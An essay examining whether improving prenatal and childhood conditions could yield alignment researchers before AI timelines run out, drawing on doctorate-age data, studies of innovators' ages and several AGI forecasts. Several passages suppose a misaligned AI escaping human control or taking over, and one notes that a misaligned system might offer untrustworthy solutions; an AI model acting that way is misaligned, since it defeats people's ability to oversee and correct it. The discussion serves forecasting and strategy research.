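# Can improving childhood conditions produce AI alignment researchers in time?

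## The proposal and the objection from timing

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Some people who work on it think that progress is limited by a shortage of good ideas, and that only unusually able people are likely to have them. If they are right, one possible response is to increase the number of such people, and one place to start is childhood, while the brain is still developing.

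A childhood cognitive intervention is a change to prenatal or childhood conditions (nutrition, toxins, health, schooling) meant to raise later cognitive ability. Iodised salt is the standard example. The developing brain needs iodine, and a severe shortage early on can cause lasting impairment.

Researchers usually state the results of such measures in IQ points. Test makers set the scale so that the population's mean is 100 and its standard deviation is 15. If scores follow a bell curve, about two people in three score between 85 and 115, one in 44 scores above 130, and one in 740 scores above 145. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* treats IQ as a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving ability, but one that is measurable and good enough for the purpose. Most of the debate makes the same assumption.

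The question also depends on AI timelines. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of capability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. People with short timelines think this date is most likely within about ten years. For a child born today, what matters is the chance that AGI has not arrived by 2050, and two people can disagree widely about that chance even if both think 2035 is the most likely year.

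### The proposal

The general case for raising IQ as philanthropy predates the current alarm about AI. Lila Rieber (2014) made it in *Consider raising IQ to do good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Her post never mentions AI. She proposed IQ as a measure of benefit that was broader than malaria cases prevented and easier to handle than GDP, because higher ability seemed likely to lead to less violence, higher wages (about 1% per IQ point for an individual), better decisions and more innovation. The interventions she thought cost-effective included nutrient supplements, particularly iodine, but also protein and iron.

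Rieber expected most of the benefits from innovation to come from the high end of the intelligence distribution, but she presumed that supplements mainly help the low end. If she is right, cheap measures such as iodised salt would mostly help people who are less likely to become alignment researchers. Her evidence on innovation is also weaker than the proposal needs. She cites findings that very intelligent people are far more likely than average people to get tenure at a research university, and that the most influential research tends to come from scientists who are brighter than their colleagues. These correlations do not show how much more research a country would get by raising its children's scores.

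Rieber recommended that philanthropists fund research rather than mostly buy iodine, because she considered the market for proven public health measures fairly saturated. She favored research into new biomedical influences on IQ and into genetic interventions, which she guessed were the most underfunded because of their stigma. Her argument did not require the benefits to arrive by any particular year. She discussed time only in response to the possible objection that childhood IQ tests are inaccurate, so that judging a new intervention takes decades. She replied that childhood scores correlate fairly well with adult ones.

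Extending this argument to alignment requires the further claim that a shortage of human insight holds the field back. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment for years before turning to human intelligence amplification (making people substantially smarter by technical means), makes this claim explicitly in his *FAQ* (2026) on whether AGI is coming too soon for such work. He describes alignment as a conceptual, philosophical and technical problem on which progress is limited by a lack of insightful, creative and careful thinking, not a lack of money. He thinks much smarter people might solve it or, if they could not, might still find another way to help, such as a stronger and lasting ban on AGI, or material progress fast enough to weaken the motive for taking risks with AI.

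Nobody has measured how able these people would have to be. One commenter under *We have to Upgrade* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong about enhancing human minds, thought that nearly everyone they knew in alignment research was in at least the top few percent of intelligence, and that the most mathematical work called for the top 0.1%, an IQ of about 146. This is one person's impression of their acquaintances, and it describes who does the work now, which may differ from who could do it. Benson-Tilsen suggests that wisdom, persistence, curiosity and philosophical insight may matter as much as intelligence. He expects these traits to be harder to amplify, so they would have to turn up by chance among the people with enhanced intelligence, which is one reason he wants the technology at scale.

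The proposal is that better conditions before birth and in childhood would raise children's later ability. Some of these children would reach whatever level of ability alignment research requires, and some of those would choose to work on it. Their ideas would then determine whether AI systems do what people intend.

### The objection in five premises

Grant every link in that chain, and the researchers may still arrive too late. Benson-Tilsen, who disagrees with the objection, gives a fuller statement of it than most people who hold it, and calls it very common. AGI will probably come within a decade or two. Even if a cohort of brilliant people were born today, they would by then still be children, or would have barely started to contribute ideas. The reduction in risk is therefore small, and anyone who wants smarter humans should work on adults. He is talking about genetic methods, but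 the reasoning does not depend on genes. In a form that covers any childhood intervention, it has five premises:

1. A child helped now will do no research for two decades or more.
2. The deadline will come sooner than that.
3. No pause in AI development will last long enough to make up the difference.
4. Help that may arrive after the deadline is worth little.
5. The same resources would work faster elsewhere.

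The sections that follow test these premises. Each contains a term or two that needs fixing first.

The total lag before a helped child does useful research is the sum of a development delay (inventing a method and showing that it works), a delivery delay (getting it to families), a growing-up delay and a training delay. The development delay is close to zero for a measure that already exists, such as iodised salt, but may be long for one that has only been proposed.

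The deadline is the event after which additional human alignment researchers can no longer change the outcome, and people disagree about which event that is. Benson-Tilsen has in mind an AGI that can improve itself and would probably take over the world shortly after it was built, so for him the deadline comes almost as soon as AGI does. *We have to Upgrade* allows two or three years between AGI and the loss of human control. One could also argue for an earlier deadline, because human researchers stop mattering once AI systems do alignment research better than they do.

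A pause is an enforced halt or slowdown of frontier AI development. It is the obvious reply to the objection that the deadline will come before the children can become researchers, since governments could use a pause to give them more time. Anyone who makes the objection has to explain why governments will not impose a pause, or why it will not last.

The objection needs a separate premise about late help because timelines are probability distributions. The first three premises imply only that the child will *probably* be late, and people often buy insurance against improbable events. The strength of the objection depends on the survival probability, which is the chance that the deadline has not arrived by a given year. This depends in turn on the hazard rate, the chance that the deadline arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the survival probability at the end of the total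 lag is 2%, the objection is close to decisive. If it is 40%, the objection only reduces the proposal's expected value, by an amount that is modest by the standards of speculative research.

The claim that other uses of the same resources would be faster could defeat the proposal on its own. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 can accept that the children would grow up in time, but should still prefer a quicker and cheaper source of alignment researchers if one exists. The two candidates are talent redirection, which moves people who already have the needed ability into alignment work, and adult enhancement, which raises the cognitive ability of adults. If neither can supply the researchers needed, a slow method may be the best available even when time is short.

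All of this concerns alignment only. Nobody needs a theory of AI timelines to justify preventing brain damage in infants.

### Who has made the objection

Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, though his version is weaker than the premises above. He gave it in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an interview of 6 April 2023, shortly after he had called in *Time* magazine for a moratorium on large AI training runs. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what the plan would be once a moratorium was in place. Yudkowsky answered that nobody would solve alignment in a few years and that he would hope for human intelligence enhancement instead. He did not think there would be time for genetically engineered humans, but then added a "maybe". In the same answer he said that a sane planet would shut AI development down and work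 on making people smarter. He thus supported the aim and doubted only that one method would work in time. He also thought that the long halt he wanted was not going to happen.

A blunter version, *We have to Upgrade*, appeared the same spring. It expressed the hope of joining human minds to machines through brain-computer interfaces, and estimated that people were about 15 years from being able to upgrade themselves, with very wide error bars, but only about 6 years from losing control of AI. A commenter reviewed the available methods and wrote that genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect and so was "only relevant for bets on long timelines". The commenter was very probably Carl Shulman, who had published a paper on embryo selection for cognitive enhancement with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 and so knew the genetic route better than most of its critics.

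His claim depends on how likely long timelines are. By his reasoning, a person who gives them a 5% chance should look elsewhere, while a person who gives them 50% should take the bet seriously. In the rest of the comment, he was also doubtful about the alternatives. He expected little from cognitive enhancement of any sort before AGI, and thought large gains in adults would be difficult because much of the variation in human ability arises in early brain development. If that is correct, intervention is most effective in the period of life farthest from a research career.

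Another commenter on the post changed careers partly because of timing. They began a neuroscience doctorate to work on enhancing human intelligence when they expected AGI in 80–100 years. Over roughly 15 years, that estimate shrank in steps to 1–5 years, while their estimate for substantial enhancement grew from 15–30 years to 50–75 years. They left the field for machine learning, then for AI safety, and concluded that buying time was more urgent than making people smarter. Academic resistance to any research that aims to improve people beyond normal health also contributed to the change.

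The objection affects funding as well as career choices. Benson-Tilsen has written that funders told him several times that they would not support reprogenetics because AGI was coming too soon for it to matter. The funders are anonymous and he seeks funding for this work, so his account does not show how common such refusals are. He supposed that a consistent funder might mean something like a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years, and protested that it makes a great difference whether the figure is 90% or 40%. If AGI is the deadline and the total lag is 20 years, the children have a 10% chance of being in time on the first figure and a 60% chance on the second. A funder who says only "too soon" could mean either figure, even though the lower one could make an otherwise hopeless grant attractive.

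Benson-Tilsen also concedes in the *FAQ* that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. But he disputes how confident anyone should be that it will, and what people who are less than certain should conclude.

### Genetic and environmental routes

The published debate about timing is mostly about reprogenetics (choosing or changing the genes of embryos or of the cells they come from). None of these people was discussing salt, lead paint or schools. *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026; the name is Benson-Tilsen's forum handle) describes reprogenetics as biotechnology that empowers parents to make genomic choices on behalf of their future children. Some forms exist, such as screening embryos with genetic scores, but the stronger forms, such as making many edits to one genome, do not yet.

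Advocates look to genes because the promised gains are large. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* attributes more than seven of every ten IQ points to genetic variation, and treats the billions of people now alive as natural experiments from which researchers can learn which variants go with higher scores. *How to Make Superbabies*, an enthusiastic essay on embryo editing, claims that 300 edits, guided by a million genomes with matching IQ scores, could give a person a stronger predisposition to genius than anyone who has ever lived. That claim is a statistical extrapolation and has not been tested in any child, but supporters accept a 20-year delay because they imagine an unprecedented result.

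Environmental measures offer nothing on that scale. Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes effective charity, reports an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that iodine supplements raise children's mental performance by 0.24 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points. The estimate draws on several small randomised trials. Four points is a large gain for such a cheap public health measure, but it applies to populations short of iodine, and rich countries have largely eliminated the deficiency. There is no reason to expect the same gain in children who already get enough iodine.

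The limit is general. Fixing a deficiency is easier than improving something that evolved, according to a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog. Removing lead or treating an infection lets a brain develop about as well as it would have without the lead or infection, but brings no further benefit. Genetic methods aim to improve development beyond that level. High heritability does not prove that environments cannot make a difference, because it describes the causes of differences among people under existing conditions and is little guide to conditions that nobody has tried. Still, no known environmental measure has effects close to those described in the essays on embryo editing.

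The delay while children grow up applies fully to environmental measures, because a child whose mother had enough iodine takes as long to reach adulthood as a child with an edited genome. The questions about the deadline, a pause and the worth of late help also carry over, since none of them depends on how the child came to be more able. Environmental measures can start sooner, as a government can iodise salt this year while embryo editing still needs years of laboratory work. The replies to the objection transfer less well. Benson-Tilsen argues that a late arrival is worth waiting for, but he has in mind a generation that includes first-rate intellects, some of them able to see what today's researchers cannot. A defender of childhood nutrition who borrows his argument has to show that it still holds for a gain of 4 IQ points.

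## How long it takes for a helped child to become a researcher

The objection's first premise is that a child helped now will do no research for two decades or more. That is roughly right for help given before birth, but less true the older the child is when help arrives. It also depends on whether "research" means a person's first useful result or their best work, which often come ten years or more apart.

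### Before any child benefits

Iodised salt needs almost no further development, but delivering it takes time. A government has to pass a rule, equip the salt producers and get the salt into kitchens. How long this takes depends mostly on money and political will, and each year it takes delays every later date by a year.

A new environmental measure takes much longer, because the people testing it have to wait for children to grow. If a trial of a new supplement for pregnant women takes two years to recruit them and follow them to birth, and the children sit an IQ test at six, the first result arrives after eight years. This assumes, as Rieber does, that childhood scores are a fair guide to adult ones. Waiting for adult scores would take about 20 years. Her preference for research over buying iodine may be good for public health, but it would add most of a decade to the lag.

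With genetic methods, the development delay comes from laboratory work. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a procedure in which technicians would repeatedly sequence and select embryos, fitting several generations of selection into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up. The main technical obstacle is making gametes (eggs and sperm) from stem cells. Shulman described the procedure in its present form in 2009, and seventeen years later Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* still lists making gametes this way, or some substitute, among the steps needed for the strong forms of reprogenetics.

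Benson-Tilsen nevertheless thinks the technology is fairly close. He argues that its developers can use genetic data from people now alive instead of raising a generation of test children. The remaining work is in stem cell biology, where experiments produce results quickly and scientists can do most of them in animals. If he is right, a genetic method would avoid the eight-year wait in the supplement example, although cautious regulators might impose a similar wait by asking to see healthy children first. Nobody knows how long the laboratory work will take.

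### The first useful result

Once a measure reaches a child, the remaining delay is the time the child takes to grow up and train as a researcher. A child helped before birth takes 18 years to grow up, and more money does not shorten that. Training time is more flexible, and there are good figures for the conventional route through a doctorate.

The *Survey of Earned Doctorates*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), covers people who receive research doctorates from American institutions each academic year. In 2024 the median recipient was 31.4 years old, according to NCSES's *Median age and age distribution of research doctorate recipients*. The median was 30.8 in computer and information sciences, 29.3 in mathematics and statistics, and 34.6 in the humanities. The humanities figure matters a little because Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment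 is partly a philosophical problem. Only 1.5% of the computing doctorates went to people aged 25 or under.

NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* gives a median age of 30.4 for computer science alone. The median time to the doctorate was 8.0 years from finishing a bachelor's degree, 6.8 years from entering graduate school and 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme. Subtracting medians gives only approximate intervals, but these suggest that recipients typically spend about a year outside graduate school and another year in it before starting the doctorate. Someone in a hurry could save some of that time without learning any less.

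Most doctoral students produce research before they graduate, so the age at which people get a doctorate overstates the age at which they first produce a useful result. The doctorate is a particularly poor marker in alignment, where so many people work without one. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, is one of the main ways into the field. Ryan Kidd of MATS described its fellows in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He gave their median age as 27. The youngest is 18, because the programme cannot take minors, and the oldest in a recent intake was between 55 and 60. About 15% have a doctorate, and 20% do not yet have a bachelor's degree.

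People already established in the field are young too. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers. Most were under 30, although 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. AE Studio, which does alignment research itself, recruited nearly all of them through posts on two internet forums, which may favour the young. Only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. A field with many recent newcomers will have a low average age for that reason alone, and the average may rise as they stay.

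From these figures, a reasonable guess is that a typical alignment researcher starts to contribute at 27, and an early starter at 22. Neither age is a measurement of when anyone's work became useful. A 27-year-old fellow may have published good research elsewhere at 24, or may produce nothing of value until 30.

### The best work

If alignment needs a few outstanding ideas more than it needs many competent papers, what matters is the age at which researchers do their best work. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) examines Nobel Prize winners in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, along with inventors whose work appears in almanacs of technology. It reports that 42% of the twentieth century's great achievements came from people in their thirties, 30% from people in their forties and 14% from people over 50. Nobody in the sample produced one before the age of 19, and only 7% did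 so by 26, the age at which Einstein and Dirac made major contributions.

The average age also rose over the century, by about eight years once Jones allowed for field and country of birth. Part of the rise could simply reflect an older population, since a country with more 50-year-olds will get more of its inventions from 50-year-olds. To separate the two effects, Jones modelled the chance that a given achievement comes from a person of age *a* as proportional to the share of the population at that age multiplied by the average innovative potential of people that age. He then split this potential into two factors. One is the productivity of fully trained people at that age. The other is the fraction of people who have finished training by then, which he modelled with an S-shaped curve:

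L(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − μ)/ω))

Here μ is the average age at which active careers begin, and ω sets how widely people vary around it. Half of future innovators have started by age μ. Jones fitted the model to American innovators, using census data for the population. He found that μ rose from about 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000, and that the age of peak ability to produce a great achievement rose from about 30 to nearly 40. He found no significant change in when careers ended. An ageing population accounted for only about 40% of the eight-year rise in μ.

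Jones attributes the trend to the accumulation of knowledge, which means each generation must learn more before it can add anything. Researchers often call this the burden of knowledge. As evidence, he cites the two world wars, which interrupted the training of many young scientists. They had to make up that training before they produced important work, as one would expect if training mattered and not just age. The trend also extends beyond geniuses. *Great Inventions Come Later in Life*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Jones's paper, mentions a similar rise in the age at which inventors receive their first patents.

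It is uncertain how far any of this applies to alignment. Alignment is a young field, so newcomers have less to read before reaching the frontier, which may be one reason people in their twenties can do so much of the work. The kind of problem may also matter. *You're probably too old to become a Nobel Prize winner*, a newspaper article in City AM, describes a 2007 study in which conceptual innovators completed their best work at 25, while experimental innovators, who build up knowledge gradually, peaked in their mid-fifties. If the missing ideas in alignment are conceptual, as Benson-Tilsen believes, researchers could plausibly peak well before 40.

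If the alignment problem is still open in the 2050s, a child helped in 2027 will have another quarter-century of literature to learn, and earlier researchers will presumably have solved the easier parts. Jones's estimates of great innovators' starting age end in 2000. If that age kept rising by eight years a century, those born in 2028 would typically start at about 36, in 2064. Estimates that end a quarter of a century ago are weak grounds for a forecast, but they do suggest that future researchers will start later than today's young researchers did.

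### A calendar for a programme starting in 2027

The table below assumes that a programme starts in 2027 with no delivery delay. It uses age 22 for an early first contribution, 27 for a typical one and 40 for the peak. For the measure that acts before birth, it assumes that the first children to benefit throughout pregnancy are born in 2028.

| When help arrives | Year of birth | Adult (18) | Early first research (22) | Typical first research (27) | Peak (40) |
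|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before birth | 2028 | 2046 | 2050 | 2055 | 2068 |
| Age 5 | 2022 | 2040 | 2044 | 2049 | 2062 |
| Age 12 | 2015 | 2033 | 2037 | 2042 | 2055 |
| Age 16 | 2011 | 2029 | 2033 | 2038 | 2051 |

A child helped before birth therefore does useful research 23 years later if they start at the earlier age, or 28 years later if they start at the typical one, and does their best work after about 41 years. The premise is still about right for a child helped at five, who takes 17 or 22 years to do useful research, but it is false for a child helped at twelve, who takes 10 or 15. The table shows only when these people could contribute if the measure worked. A programme that reached 16-year-olds without improving their ability would produce no additional researchers in 2038 or any other year.

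These dates also apply only to the first birth cohort. A programme that acts before birth helps one cohort a year, so the number of researchers it produces grows slowly, one cohort at a time. Suppose each cohort yields one extra alignment researcher, who starts work at 27. There would be one in 2055, six in 2060, 11 in 2065 and 21 in 2075. After *k* years they would have done k(k + 1)/2 researcher-years of work in total. That comes to 210 from 2055 to 2074, half of it in the last six years. If each cohort yielded a hundred researchers, these totals would be a hundred times larger, but the timing would be the same.

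Some measures reach children of many ages at once. Removing lead from a city's water, for instance, changes conditions for every child in the city on the same day. If such a measure worked equally well at every age from 5 to 16, it would reach 12 year groups in 2027, and the first children helped would turn 27 in 2038 instead of 2055. After that, only one more year group would turn 27 each year.

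People born in the same year finish training at very different ages. According to NCSES, about 52% of new computing doctorate recipients are 30 or under, and about 83% are 35 or under. If the same shares held for children born in 2028, about half of those who eventually earn a computing doctorate would have it by 2058, and about five in six by 2063. These dates are a better guide to when the programme would change the field than the date the first participant finishes. The first date matters more if one person's idea could be decisive, but nobody can know in advance that the first person to finish will be the one who has it.

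### How much faster it could go

The careers described so far are ordinary, but advocates hope for exceptional people. Some children finish school early. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running American project, has followed thousands of people who scored in the top 1% in mathematics as young adolescents. *When Less Is More* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2012) used 40 years of the project's data and matched 363 students who had skipped a grade with 657 similar students who had not. The grade skippers were more likely to pursue advanced degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and to publish in those fields.

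*When Less is More* reports that the grade skippers also earned their degrees and published their first papers at younger ages, and that by age 50 they had more citations and more highly cited papers. The results were consistent for men but less so for women, who were more likely to pursue advanced degrees in medicine or law. Students weren't randomly assigned to skip grades, so some of the difference in later success may come from ambition or parental support that the matching didn't account for.

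That doubt matters less for the lag than for the citations, because skipping a grade removes a year of school whatever its effect on a person's eventual output. A student who entered university at 15 instead of 18 would save three years. But savings this large are open mainly to children who are already far ahead of their classmates, and a measure that raises the average child's score by 4 IQ points will put few children in that position.

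Skipping the doctorate saves more time. In a MATS analysis of the programme's alumni, the highest qualification was a bachelor's degree for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a doctorate for 20%. Yet 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common form was a LessWrong post (45%), which is easier to publish than a journal article, although much of the field's serious discussion takes place there. MATS also reported that 48% of the 63 participants in its winter 2023–24 programme were still studying for a degree.

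The median time from starting a doctoral programme in computer science to receiving the degree is 5.7 years, so skipping the doctorate could save up to six years. The true saving is smaller, because doctoral students usually contribute before they finish. Skipping it can also leave people with less research experience. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd said that people who come to MATS with more of this experience do much better on average, and that a strong option for many people is to stay in academia and finish a doctorate. He also thought that young people had a real chance because they had grown used to the newest AI tools. For most people, the training programmes themselves save months at most. Only 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

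With all these shortcuts, a child born in 2028 would enter university at 15, graduate at 18 or 19, go straight into a mentoring programme and have a useful result at 19 or 20. That would be in 2047 or 2048, 20 or 21 years after the childhood programme starts. A much shorter time would require a researcher younger than anyone in Jones's sample of great achievers, although a useful result is a much lower standard than a Nobel Prize. So 20 years is close to the minimum for a measure that acts before birth, and it would take a prodigy to achieve it.

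Helping adolescents instead of younger children shortens the lag far more than any shortcut in education. A 16-year-old helped in 2027 could be contributing in 2033, or perhaps a year earlier if they have skipped a grade. But it is hard to find a measure that does much at that age. If Shulman is right about the importance of early brain development, the measures with the shortest lag will tend to have the smallest effects. Better schooling is still possible at 16, as is treating an illness or deficiency that is holding a teenager back. Telling able pupils about alignment would be quicker still, but that is talent redirection rather than an improvement in childhood conditions.

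### The figures people use in the debate

One critic of reprogenetics has put the delay at at least 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen replied that 15 to 20 years was possible, because he thought the mathematician John von Neumann had begun making significant contributions at about 20. The *FAQ* gives a delay of at least 15 or 20 years while the children grow up.

The critic's range fits a child helped before birth who starts research early, but it is a few years too short for a typical career. The lower end of Benson-Tilsen's range looks unattainable because it would require useful research from a 15-year-old, and his own example, von Neumann, supports 20. Von Neumann is also a poor model for a child whose mother merely had enough iodine, although advocates of strong genetic enhancement can claim to be aiming for people like him.

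Both ranges also leave out the time before the child is conceived. This may be short for iodised salt, but it could be long for a technology that does not yet exist. If a method took ten years to develop, 20 to 25 years would become 30 to 35. Adult enhancement avoids the wait for a child to grow up, but it also takes time to develop. Benson-Tilsen does not seem to expect results in 20 years. The *FAQ* illustrates the value of speeding up the work by comparing a world saved in 40 years with one saved in 50.

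*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives the longest horizon. It concluded that choosing among embryos created by in vitro fertilisation might, on its own, have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, and that large effects could accumulate over several generations. Gametes made from stem cells, it added, could amplify the effects greatly. The 50-year horizon is compatible with the critic's 20 to 25 years, which is the time until one child can do research, because it covers effects on a whole society and these need many cohorts of adults. By 2064, 50 years after the paper, the oldest children of a prenatal programme begun in 2027 would be 36, and a typical researcher among them would have been working for nine years.

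## When the deadline falls

A child whose mother gets help in 2027 could start useful research in about 2050, or in 2055 on a more typical career path. The objection's second premise is that the deadline will come before then. Forecasters put the chance of that between about 40% and about 90%. Their estimates differ partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they are forecasting different events.

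### Which event is the deadline

The earliest candidate for the deadline is when AI systems become better than people at alignment research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, predicts the dates of two milestones on either side of that point. The first is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would include alignment research. Coding is only part of alignment research, so AI should take over the research sometime between the two.

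The forecast gap between the automated coder and top-expert AI is a few years. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. His median for top-expert AI was 2030 in a distribution that circulated the same year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the update expected the coder slightly sooner than Lifland did but top-expert AI later, so forecasters can disagree about the gap as well as the dates. In its July 2026 list of AGI questions, the forecasting site Metaculus put "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032.

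The deadline may also depend on how able the researcher is. AI systems will presumably match an ordinary newcomer to alignment before they match the best person in the field. Advocates of genetic enhancement hope for people well above today's best, who might stay useful longest. A measure that raises IQ by 4 points would mostly add competent researchers of the kind the field already has, and AI would make them redundant sooner. The early dates therefore matter more for iodine than for embryo editing.

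A later candidate is the point at which AI could take control from humanity. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, uses roughly this threshold in Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this point because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be badly disrupted. Benson-Tilsen thinks the loss of control follows AGI almost immediately. If it takes longer, human researchers may have some useful years after AI first matches them, provided anyone still needs their work.

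They might, because someone has to check and direct what the AI systems produce. For example, in late November 2026 Inc. Russia reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used its Claude model to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The first version ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finished a series of technical checks within a week, and the proof passed all the main ones. Mathematicians still have to make sense of it, and the organization that offers a $1 million prize for a solution has not yet accepted it.

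Alignment researchers have no program like Lean that can certify that a highly capable AI system will do what people intend. If the system proposing a solution may itself be misaligned, people also have a reason not to trust its solution without checking it. Able humans could therefore remain valuable as judges even after AI surpasses them at producing ideas. But their judgment matters only while they can stop a system they distrust, so the need for human checking extends the deadline only until people lose control of AI.

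AGI on its own is a poor deadline, because some researchers think it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026, and 22.3% of them said that AGI existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. If they are right, alignment researchers still have plenty of work to do after AGI arrives.

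### From a forecast to a survival probability

The survival probability is 100% minus a forecast's probability that the deadline will have fallen by a given year. People usually quote the median, the year in which both probabilities equal 50%. The median doesn't show how slowly the survival probability falls afterwards, which is what matters for a child born in 2028.

Kokotajlo's distribution for top-expert AI is a good example because he is among the best-known proponents of short timelines. As Forethought presents it, the single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on each side, runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for later.

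Kokotajlo's forecast of 2030 still leaves the child a little over a 10% chance. Most of the risk comes early. He gives the world a 24% chance of reaching January 2037 without top-expert AI, and if it does, the chance of also getting past 2050 without it is better than 40%.

A median can also make AGI by a given date seem more likely than forecasters think it is. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives 2050 as the median date for AGI from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), surveyed from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, makes that date conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the experts gave an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the survival probability, the chance of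 no AGI by then, is 60% rather than 50%. These figures are approximate because the calculation multiplies the medians of two sets of answers.

Ord's forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years. He gives no figure for 2050, but we can estimate one by assuming that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with a different width on each side of the median. Fitted to Ord's three numbers, the curve gives a 21% chance of transformative AI within five years, close to his own "about a 1 in 5". It gives about a 34% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2050. The same method applied to Kokotajlo's median and upper limit reproduces the 24% that he leaves for the years after January 2037, so the assumption seems reasonable for both forecasts.

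| Forecast | Event | Median | Chance it has not happened by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, as reported by Forethought | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | A little over 10% |
| Ord, in Forethought | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of progress | 2038 | About a third (estimated) |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, as reported by Lee | AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | 2050, if before 2100 | About 60% |
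| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Not stated, but below 50% |
| Brendan Halstead, in AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Before 2030 | Below 20% |

Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, so the chance that none exists by 2050 must be below 20%. His row is the least useful guide to the deadline, because an automated coder could arrive before the deadline does. An AI system could make human alignment researchers redundant, or escape human control, well before it could do 90% of office work at an acceptable price, so the panel's 60% is probably too high as an estimate of the chance that the deadline falls after 2050.

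The second premise is true on Kokotajlo's or Ord's figures, in the sense that the deadline will probably come first, but narrowly false on the panel's. The highest chance in the table that the child will be ready before the deadline is almost six times the lowest.

Children who are older when they are helped are more likely to become researchers in time. A typical researcher helped before birth would start in 2055, and by the same estimates the chance of that being in time is about 8% for Kokotajlo and 30% for Ord. For a child helped at 12, who would typically start in 2042, the chances are about 17% and 43%. For a teenager helped at 16, who would start in 2038, they are 22% and 50%. Helping at 16 rather than before birth nearly triples the chance on Kokotajlo's estimate and raises it by about two-thirds on Ord's.

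The AI Futures Project used to be unclear about whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown, and some of its members explicitly assumed there would be none. Its newer forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments to intervene can treat them as lower limits on the survival probability.

### How much confidence the evidence allows

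Ord thinks nearly everyone should have a distribution about as broad as these. His main argument is that well-informed people disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable. In early 2025, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, expected something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" almost certainly no later than 2030. Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who is sure of one view must think it very unlikely that equally capable people who disagree are closer to the truth.

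He adds that most of these people are less certain than their reputations suggest. When Epoch AI collected leading estimates in 2023, each had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Surveys in 2022 and 2023 asked AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate forecast of the time remaining fell by about 30% in a year, but its 80% interval still ran from years to centuries.

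The argument's weak point is that disagreement should widen a forecast only if both sides have been about equally reliable, and recently they have not been. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that experts, superforecasters and the public had mostly expected too little. So had Todd himself. In August 2025, as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

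An even larger error appears in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that the forecasting research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an important unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd thinks AI probably solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may take years to validate the result. This gives little support to any researcher's claim to know what AI will be unable to do in 2050.

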